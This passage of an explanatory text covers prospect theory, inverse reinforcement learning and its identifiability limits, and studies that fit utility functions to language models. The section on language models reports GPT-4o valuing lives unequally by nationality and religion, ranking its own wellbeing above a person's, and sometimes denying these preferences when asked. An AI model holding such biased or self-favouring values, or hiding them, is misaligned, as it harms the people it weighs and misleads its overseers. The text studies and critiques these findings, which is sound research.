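where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses, u(y) is negative and λ measures loss aversion.

This theory offers another explanation of why Pia buys both insurance and a lottery ticket. She may overweight the 5% chance of losing her boat and the 0.1% chance of a prize, so her utility for wealth doesn't have to bend in two directions. The theory also fits the choices between programmes for 600 sick people. People choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, which look like gains, and gamble when they are described as deaths, which look like losses.

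Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reported in 2020 that 12 of its 13 main comparisons replicated, although some effects were weaker. Psychologists still argue about how general loss aversion is. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, extends the trade-off method to measure loss aversion as well as utility without assuming a formula for either.

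Prospect theory describes how people choose, and few people defend it as advice. An adviser helping Pia needs to know how much she values the boat, but shouldn't copy her misjudgments of probability. Wakker and Deneffe designed the trade-off method for this purpose. In their approach, an adviser measures the client's utilities in a way that doesn't depend on how she weights probabilities, then applies the expected-utility formula with the best available probabilities. Loss aversion is harder to handle, because an adviser must decide whether Tom dreads losses for their own sake or is only reacting to how someone described the bet.

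### Letting a computer find the formula

Theorists invented all of these formulas and usually tested them on small sets of gambles. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues instead collected online participants' choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles and had neural networks learn the formulas.

The researchers began with theories that had a fixed general form. In one, a network could learn any utility function but had to use the stated probabilities. In another, it could also learn how to weight those probabilities. The researchers then relaxed the form further and tested how well each version predicted people's choices in pairs of gambles it had not been trained on. Learned versions of prospect theory predicted choices better than learned versions of expected utility, but the most accurate predictions came from networks in which the value of a gamble could depend on the other gamble in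 the pair.

That violates both expected-utility theory and prospect theory, which give each gamble a value that doesn't depend on the other gamble. Peterson and colleagues also found a simpler model that predicted almost as well. It contains two utility functions and two weighting functions, and a network sets how they are mixed for each pair of gambles.

The model predicts what share of people will choose each gamble, so a mixture of two utility functions could arise because different people follow different rules, and it doesn't show that each participant has both. To tell whether individuals have both, researchers would need many choices from each person, as in the experiments with fifty budgets.

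Tobias Thomas and colleagues reported in 2024 that when one gamble was plainly better than the other, the online participants split their choices more evenly between the two than participants in laboratory studies did. They suspected that the online participants chose more carelessly. To test this, they trained a network on laboratory choices and added random errors to its predictions. With these errors, the network predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them. Some of what a network learns from such data may therefore reflect inattention rather than people's utility functions.

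Ori Plonsky and colleagues reported in 2025 that psychological theory still helps predict choices between gambles. When they gave a standard machine-learning method the predictions and components of an existing theory of choice, it predicted these choices better than neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and it also carried over better to new experiments.

In the same year, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including some on gambling. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. But Centaur has no separate utility function to inspect. An adviser could use it to predict whether Tom will take a bet, but would still have to work out how much of the prediction reflects what Tom wants rather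 than his mistakes.

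## How goals are inferred from behaviour in sequential tasks

An experimenter can ask Tom about one bet after another. An observer can't question an animal or a driver filmed from a bridge this way, and so has to infer their goals from their actions. These actions also come in sequences, and an action may matter only because of what it makes possible later.

Juno, a cat, starts each afternoon in the garden. She can go straight into the house, where her afternoon ends, or go into the shed first and reach the house through its back door. Computer scientists describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*. It has *states* (garden, shed and house), *actions* the agent can take in each state, and probabilities for which state follows each action. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A *reward function* assigns utility to each step, and this reward may depend on the state,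 the action and the next state.

Most models also assume *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a path that yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Juno gets a reward of 1 for entering the shed and 0 for everything else. The route through the shed is then worth 1 and the direct route 0. In terms of lotteries, each path is an outcome, and its discounted total reward is its utility. If chance affects the path, a policy is a lottery over paths, and the best policy has the highest expected utility.

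### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning normally starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem of inferring the reward function an agent is maximising from its optimal behaviour in a given environment. They hoped to use this to teach machines skills from an expert's example and to find out what natural systems are maximising.

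A zoologist who wants to know what Juno likes needs the true reward function, but an engineer who only wants to reproduce a skill may not. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can learn to perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function.

Ng and Russell first considered rewards that depend only on the current state. Such a reward is the same whatever the agent does next, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an action is then optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. Let s be Juno's reward for being in the shed and h her reward for being in the house. Going to the shed is worth s + 0.9h from there on, and going to the house is worth h,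 so going to the shed is optimal whenever s is at least 0.1h. Infinitely many pairs of rewards meet this condition, including s = h = 0, which makes every policy optimal.

Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing, from the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If Juno's rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, this method assigns a reward of 1 to the shed and −1 to the house. That is a single answer, but nothing Juno did suggests that she hates the house.

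### Three models of how goals produce behaviour

To infer a reward function, we need a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an agent's goals and beliefs produce its choices, including its mistakes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse the three most widely used models. All three can be stated using Q, the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the garden, Q is 1 for the shed and 0 for the house.

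- An *optimal* agent takes only actions with the highest Q.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q), so it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If β is 1, Juno goes to the shed on 73% of afternoons, and if β is 3, on 95%.
- A *maximum causal entropy* agent maximises its expected total plus a bonus for varying its behaviour. The bonus at each step is a weight α times the entropy of the agent's choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

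The last two models can disagree, because a maximum causal entropy agent gains from having several acceptable options later. Suppose Juno chooses between a kitchen with a bowl of tuna worth 1.5 and a porch with two bowls of biscuits worth 1 each, and eats one bowl a step after choosing. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational Juno goes to the kitchen 61% of the time. With α = 1, a maximum causal entropy Juno goes to the porch 54% of the time, although each bowl there is worth less. Skalse and Abate point out that people do something similar when they take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections they might miss.

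If Juno is optimal and always goes through the shed, we learn only that no other route is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational and we know that β is 1, we can also infer how much better the shed route is from how often she takes the direct one instead. If she goes through the shed 73% of the time and takes the direct route 27% of the time, the shed route must be worth about 1 more, because the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1.

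Skalse and Abate prove that this advantage is general. An observer who knows the environment, the discount factor and the complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy agent can work out how the agent's reward function ranks every policy in that environment. With an optimal agent, this is generally impossible unless there is only one state and two actions. For example, if Juno could also reach the house by the road, we couldn't tell from her perfect record in the shed which of the other two routes she would take if somebody closed her usual one.

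### Moving reward along a path

Even a complete ranking of policies doesn't determine the reward for each step. Choose any number Φ(s), called a *potential*, for each state s, with 0 for the state where the task ends. Then change the reward for every step from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential shaping*. If the shed has a potential of −2 and the other states have 0, the shaping changes Juno's rewards as follows.

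| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Garden to shed | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −0.8 |
| Shed to house | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − (−2) = 2 |
| Garden to house | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total through the shed | 1 | −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1 |

The reward function R describes a cat that likes going into the shed, while R′ describes one that dislikes going in but loves coming out at the back. Each route has the same total reward under both functions, so Juno behaves the same way under either, whichever of the three models is right.

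The totals agree because the potentials cancel along a path. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every path from that starting point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that potential shaping corresponds to adding a constant to every path's utility, provided all starting states have the same potential. When utility is divided into steps, potential shaping is the equivalent of moving the arbitrary zero of a utility scale.

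Suppose the owner locks the shed's back door, so that a cat who goes in has to stay there. Juno could never stay in the shed before, so we couldn't infer the reward for staying from her behaviour. If we set that reward to 0 in both functions, the shed is the better choice under R, where it is worth 1, but the house is the better choice under R′, where the shed is now worth −0.8.

The missing reward causes this reversal. If we had applied the formula to staying too, R′ would give 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.2 for every further step in the shed. The discounted total of those rewards is 1.8, which brings the value of going in back to 1. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping applied to every step never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are.

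Changing the discount factor can reverse the recommendation even when the door is open. If γ falls to 0.3, the shed route is still worth 1 under R, but −0.8 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.2 under R′.

### Small changes and small mistakes

When actions have uncertain results, an observer faces another ambiguity. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to land on the square to its right, the one above that, or the one below that. The other directions work the same way. Here are two reward functions the agent might have.

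| Where the step ends | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under the first function and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so no behaviour on this grid could distinguish the functions. But once the grid dries and the agent always moves in the direction it tries to go, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

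Skalse and Abate measure how bad this can get using a distance between two reward functions in a given environment. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Suppose an observer watches an agent in one environment and wants to use the inferred reward function in another. If the transition probabilities differ at all, the functions that fit the agent's behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1. This is true for all three behavioural models, even with unlimited data.

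They prove a similar result about mistakes in the behavioural model. If the observer assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. This holds in every environment where actions make a difference. Suppose Juno's true reward is 1 for entering the shed and her discount factor is 0.89, but we assume 0.9. Rewards of −179 for going in and 200 for coming out would then fit her behaviour, since −179 + 0.9 × 200 = 1. At her real discount factor, they total −179 + 0.89 × 200 = −1, which implies that she should stay out.

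If Juno is Boltzmann-rational, using the wrong value of β is harmless, because it makes all our inferred rewards too large or too small by the same factor and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only mistake about a Boltzmann-rational agent that always preserves the ranking. If we only want to know the best policy, we can use the Boltzmann model for any agent that tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If we instead model the agent as optimal, no mistake about how it behaves is harmless.

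These worst-case results show that some of the reward functions that fit are badly wrong, but an algorithm needn't choose one of those, and rewards of −179 followed by 200 are implausible for a cat. Skalse and Abate show that restrictions on the reward function can remove some of the ambiguity. If only one kind of step can carry a reward, for example, R is allowed and R′ is not. But this helps only if the restriction is true, and Juno may really enjoy coming out at the back. More accurate behavioural models still seem to help. In experiments by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models led to smaller ones.

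The usual form of discounting may be wrong for people. Many behavioural scientists think people discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30).

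| | Value of exercising | Value of going home |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 0 without buying, −1 after buying |
| After buying | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | 0 |

Suppose someone buys a gym membership in order to exercise, but then goes home instead. An observer who assumes that her discount factor is constant would have to conclude that she likes buying memberships. An agent's preferences stay the same as time passes only if her discount factor is constant. If it varies, it isn't clear whether the best policy is to exercise, as she planned, or to go home, as she now prefers. Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer with the right model of an agent whose discount factor varies generally can't infer enough about her rewards to identify the optimal policy.

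### When we don't know how the agent errs

So far the observer has started with a behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer has to infer the model as well. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of the agent's rationality and biases. They also assume ideal conditions for the observer, including perfect knowledge of what the agent would do in every state.

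If Juno always goes through the shed, at least three explanations fit.

| Her planner | Her reward for entering the shed |
|---|---|
| Takes the best route | 1 |
| Takes the worst route | −1 |
| Goes through the shed whatever the rewards are | 0 |

Every reward function fits Juno's behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. We can also assume that the planner is optimal and that the reward function rewards exactly what she does, as Shah does for the twitching robot. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because a cat that always takes the worst route under the negated reward function behaves just like a rational cat in every environment.

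An assistant that can't rule out any reward function has no policy that is safe under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. A policy's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best policy. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that we can't rule out the second and third explanations, contrived as they seem, by choosing the simplest explanation. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

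1. Any explanation that fits lets us compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few lines of code produce a planner that always outputs it, and a reward of 0 everywhere takes almost no code. The explanation on which Juno has no goal is therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Given any sensible explanation, we can put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner. The result is about as simple and says that the agent wants the opposite.

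A few extra bits of code are weak grounds for rejecting an explanation, even though the usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Which explanation is shorter by a few bits depends on the programming language, and finding the smallest number in a list is no harder than finding the largest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a human being is *more* complex than the silly ones. It has to say how strong each bias is, such as how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. The complete policy already contains these effects, but calling them mistakes requires judgments that the policy doesn't contain and that vary between people. Paul Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to Allais's questions were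 rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The claim about complexity is a conjecture and is less secure than the proofs. But step 3 doesn't depend on it, and step 3 alone leaves open whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

People regularly infer each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. A weak one is that Juno gets more of what she wants than she would by wandering at random. That excludes the second and third rows of the table, but it doesn't settle how to interpret a cat that goes to the shed on 73% of afternoons, since on the other 27% she could have made a mistake or wanted to be indoors.

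Researchers have tried stronger assumptions. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and looking only a few steps ahead. In 2019 Shah and colleagues had a program learn the biases from data, either by starting from a nearly rational planner or by using tasks with known rewards, but they ran into serious practical difficulties. A third approach treats apparent biases as the best use of a limited brain in the conditions in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

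Every explanation in the table yields the same policy, so someone who only wants to predict Juno doesn't need to choose between them. An owner who wants to please her does, because leaving the shed open is kind if the first explanation is true but cruel if the second is. The owner has to make some assumption about how cats make mistakes, and can't get it from the cat's behaviour alone.

### What narrows the ambiguity

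If we have a trustworthy behavioural model, other evidence, such as behaviour under different conditions, can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that maximise causal entropy and whose rewards depend only on the state and the action. It proposes watching such an agent pursue the same rewards with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

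Juno shows why this works. With a discount factor of 0.9, her behaviour tells us that

reward for going in + 0.9 × reward for coming out = 1.

Suppose we could also watch her with a discount factor of 0.5. The shed route would still be worth 1 under R, but it would be worth −0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 under R′. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she will go through the shed 73% of the time under R and 55% under R′. Either result gives us a second equation, which together with the first determines both rewards. A discount factor can stand for the chance that a task will continue, so an experimenter can sometimes lower it by interrupting more often.

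Choices between lotteries over whole paths reveal individual rewards that an agent's ordinary actions reveal only in combination. On the slippery grid, the agent could never choose between landing straight to the right and landing diagonally. If we offer it one or the other for certain, an agent with the first reward function is indifferent, while one with the second prefers the diagonal. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete set of such preferences determines the reward function except for its scale, potential shaping and the rewards for steps that can't occur. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result in sequential form. If the lotteries can also include imaginary paths, such as staying in a locked shed, Skalse and Abate show that only the scale and potential shaping remain undetermined. In practice, an experimenter can rarely offer whole paths as prizes.

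We can instead ask people which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Comparisons of short fragments are especially informative. Suppose a person has the same rewards as Juno and her answers are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. When asked to compare entering the shed with nothing happening, she will choose entering 73% of the time if her rewards are R and 31% of the time if they are R′. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine every reward except those for impossible steps. Comparisons of complete paths cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, because the potentials cancel.

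Perfect answers would be less useful than these noisy ones. Someone who never made a mistake would always say that entering is better, whether it was worth 1 or 100 to her. When people do make mistakes, the frequency of those mistakes shows how large the difference in value is, much as it showed Mosteller and Nogee when their bettors were indifferent. But this works only if we know exactly how mistakes depend on value.

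That assumption fails if some options are incomparable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that someone who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine that learns from her choices, because she may choose differently the next time. A collector who picks the Fabergé egg half the time and the wedding album half the time would seem to value them equally. Letting her answer "I can't compare them" would avoid that mistake.

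Finally, we need evidence about what the agent believes, because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices, as they did with Omar's bets. Even a small error about those beliefs can matter. Skalse and Abate prove the same result for a small error in the assumed transition probabilities behind an agent's choices as for a small error in the discount factor.

Benavoli and colleagues describe a shop employee who must decide whether to refund a customer for a faulty product. She can pay at once, refuse, or ask the customer to send the product back for inspection. If she refuses without an inspection, she may think the customer is lying, or she may care more about the shop's money than about its returns policy. But if she inspects the product, finds it broken and still refuses, she can't be refusing because she doubts the customer's story.

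## Consistency and fitted utilities in language models

A language model is a program that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a text. Researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times with no memory of earlier answers carried over, so they can test its preferences far more thoroughly than a shopper's or a bettor's. Interpreting the answers is harder, because a model that has learned from the writing of millions of people may answer differently when the wording changes.

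### Twenty answers to every question

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) reports tests of 23 models on 500 possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Five of the models were proprietary: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. The other 18 were open models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The method has four steps.

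1. Ask the model which of two events it would prefer, and allow only the answers "A" and "B". Ask ten times with the events in one order and ten times in the other.
2. Record how often it chose each event.
3. Assume that the utility of each event varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve. Find the mean μ and spread σ for each event that best reproduce the recorded frequencies.
4. Use these utilities to predict the model's choices in pairs that played no part in the fitting.

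Step 3 uses a *random-utility model*, in which the probability of choosing event x over event y is

P = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose a horse has mean utility 0.9 and a kayak 0.3, and both have a spread of 0.5. The model should then choose the horse 80% of the time.

The 500 events form 124,750 pairs. By default the method uses only about 9,000 of them, concentrating on pairs whose estimated utilities are close and on events that have had few comparisons.

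Asking in both orders matters because models often favour an option for its position in the question. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Averaged over both orders, it chose each option 50% of the time, which the method treats as indifference. That seems reasonable here, since GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Across many models, averaging the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices.

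In the conference version of the paper, later in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted which event the model would favour in 92.0% of new pairs. Utilities fitted to random answers were correct in 50.3%. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge used as the measure of scale (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of events formed a cycle.

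To test expected utility, the researchers added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the list and fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another event. If $100 has utility 0.6 and $0 has −0.4, the lottery should have utility 0.1. The average difference between fitted and expected utilities shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. It also shrank, less steeply, when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, such as the probability of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

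The fitting does not force a lottery's utility to equal the average utility of its prizes, so this is a real test. The result is only evidence of a trend, though, and some error remained. The size of that error also depends on assuming that the noise follows a bell curve, because a different assumption would change the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities outside the A-or-B answers. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also estimated utilities from a model's internal activations as it processed a description. These estimates were poor for a Llama model with one billion parameters, but for one with 70 billion they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted to choices.

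### Ten lives for one

The most disputed results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people from each country whom an option would save from a terminal illness, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

The researchers then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist's life. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

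The logarithm can turn a modest difference in utility into a high exchange rate. Suppose two countries have the same a, and their values of b differ by 0.92. If a is 0.4, the exchange rate is e^(0.92/0.4), or about 10 to 1. If a is 0.8, it is only about 3 to 1. A high rate may therefore mean that the model hardly responds to the number of lives, even if its preference between the countries is mild.

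Critics who reran the experiment with the published code doubted that the models understood the question as a choice about whom to save. One critic asked GPT-4o mini to choose between a Muslim being saved from a terminal illness and receiving $30. With the options in that order, it chose the money 68% of the time, and it explained its choice as if the options were two pieces of news, one of which would benefit it personally. With the order reversed, it almost always chose to save the person. One of the researchers replied that the model always chose to save the person when he tried the prompt, and that sums of money had ranked near the bottom in the actual experiment.

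The critic then rewrote the options to include who would die as well as who would be saved. Under the researchers' interpretation, the choice was still the same, but the preferences between religions and between nationalities became much weaker in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Another rerun, in late 2025, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" at the top of a list of groups to save and "illegal aliens" near the bottom, although the two labels describe the same people. The model assigned two utilities to one outcome, as did the people who chose differently when a programme's results were described as deaths.

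Mazeika and colleagues had checked for effects of wording and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar utilities in seven languages, with different labels and punctuation, with rephrased questions, and after long passages of software engineering. These checks support the broad ranking more than the exchange rates, because a list that runs from a coffee mug to an asteroid strike can keep nearly the same order while the small differences between nationalities change a lot. The questions in these checks also didn't state what would happen to the people in the other option.

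The researchers also said, in reply to critics, that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. They suggested that answers given without reasoning reflect quick values and answers given after reasoning reflect considered ones. If so, "ten lives for one" describes GPT-4o's quick answers to one form of question, and anyone planning to let a model reason about medical priorities would need to measure its considered answers.

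Critics also doubted that the letter a model chooses predicts how it will act. The researchers replied that we would worry about a person who said he hated people from some country, even without evidence that he would hurt them. That is a good reason to study the answers, but even the question about the painting only asked a model what it would do, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would follow its exchange rates if it were allocating ambulances.

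### Seven versions of the same statement

If a model prefers one event to another, it should still prefer the first when the first is improved. In *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar used this idea to test ten models. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another model. They then asked the models to compare every step with each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair.

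A model passed on a ladder and a fixed statement if it never chose a higher step over the statement less often than a lower one. The average pass rate was 59.5%, but when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So the models could usually tell which step was better, but their choices between a step and the fixed statement didn't always reflect this.

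For six models, the researchers measured the pass rate with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model tested both with and without it, except GLM-4.5. Larger models didn't consistently do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini outscored the full GPT-5.4 in both modes. Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3B and Mistral Small were tested in only one mode, and each scored about 60%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't simply increase with scale.

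The disagreement with the 92% for GPT-4o is smaller than it looks. A ladder has six upward steps, and a model fails if it reverses any of them. If a model independently got each step right 92% of the time, it would pass 0.92⁶, or 61%, of ladders. Neighbouring rungs are also much closer in value than two random events from a list of 500.

The pass rate also has flaws. A model that chooses every step of a ladder equally often passes, even if it ignores the improvements, and Opus 4.6, which has the highest score, was noticeably unresponsive to them. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text scored just 10.1%, although its choices followed a rising curve about as closely as those of any model. The researchers read its exact probabilities instead of counting 20 answers, so even a tiny dip in those probabilities could count as a failure. Without this model, the average pass rate would be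 62.8%.

Failures varied by subject. With reasoning, models passed on 89% of comparisons about life and species, but only 43% about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that models reproduce real disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, we shouldn't expect one utility function to describe a model's answers on every subject.

### Which axioms fail

In *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested models from several families on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Those that didn't reason failed so often that the researchers did not estimate utilities for them. Some tests stated a clear goal, while others left the model to decide what mattered. Success on tests with a stated goal may only show that a model can follow an instruction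 and do the arithmetic.

They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. When it had to choose between a sure sum and a gamble for a larger one, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. It showed almost no distortion of probabilities and little loss aversion, although they hadn't told it to maximise money. When told to feel even mild fear, it stopped gambling entirely. A model's utilities can therefore change with its prompt.

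Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance to one with unknown chances. This need not violate expected-utility theory, because the model might assign the unknown gamble a lower chance of winning. Ruling out that explanation requires a second bet on the opposite result, as in Ellsberg's puzzle.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, July 2026) reports a test of twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, on choices between investments. One option might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another a return of 12% and a deviation of 20%. Each model was told only to choose the option it preferred, in a single token and without reasoning.

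Before a model produces a token, it computes a score for every possible token. The chance of each token is proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ, the *temperature*, sets how random the output is. At a temperature of 1, a score for "A" that is one unit higher than the score for "B" makes "A" about 2.7 times as likely. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses by the same formula, with utilities in place of scores, so Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities. With open models, they could observe the scores directly.

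Any list of scores for a single question fits the formula, so the test of this reading is whether the scores stay the same when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The models' preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and the models almost always rejected an investment with a lower return and more risk than another. But an investment's score could change when it was moved to another place in the menu, or when a third investment was added that was plainly worse than one of the first two. These failures seldom reversed a ranking unless the model was close to indifferent, but they changed how strongly it favoured one option.

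The names of the axioms can mislead. The third-option test concerns the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that the odds between two options shouldn't depend on what else is on the menu. This is related to the rule about taking the last apple, and a model could break it without making the Allais choices. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" to mean that a model answers with a label from the menu, while Mazeika and colleagues took frequent, decisive choices as a sign of completeness. Neither measure detects a preferential gap like the collector's, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot reply that the options are incomparable. A better test would take a pair on which the model is evenly split, such as the car and $3,000, and check whether adding one dollar makes the model favor the money.

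All twelve models in the first study avoided risk to some degree, whereas Qwen3-4B maximised the average payoff. The twelve models answered questions about investments described by their risk, without reasoning first, while Qwen3-4B reasoned about gambles whose average payoff it could calculate. Either the reasoning or the type of question could explain the different results. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the same models the same questions with and without reasoning.

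### When averaging creates a ranking

Moral choices lacked the near-perfect transitivity found in choices between investments. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok without reasoning. Each question described violations of two moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and told the model to choose the morally worse one, without saying how to rank the principles.

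Seven principles make 21 pairs. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. The researchers applied three standards.

| Standard | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, which it follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings, with the model drawing one at random for each answer | 13 of 60 |

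GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6. DeepSeek passed the first in 9 and the second in none.

A model can meet the first standard and fail the third. Suppose it judges A worse than B 90% of the time and B worse than C 90% of the time. If it were drawing from a mixture of rankings, it would have to judge A worse than C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no mixture fits, although its majority choices still give the ranking A, B, C, from worst to best.

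Passing the first standard in 60% of sets is much better than chance, since a model that decided every pair by tossing a coin would pass about once in 400 tries. The result may also be compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because seven principles form 35 triples and a single cycle is enough to fail. If 1.5% of triples formed cycles independently, about 59% of sets would pass.

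The effect of order is harder to reconcile with a fixed set of values. Wasson and colleagues could compare the two orders of presentation in 30 cases, and in 26 of them the ranking or the violations differed. When they averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, however, every model except Llama 4 had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. An invented example shows how averaging can produce this result.

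| | A judged worse than B | B judged worse than C | A judged worse than C | Majority pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% | A, B, C, then A again |
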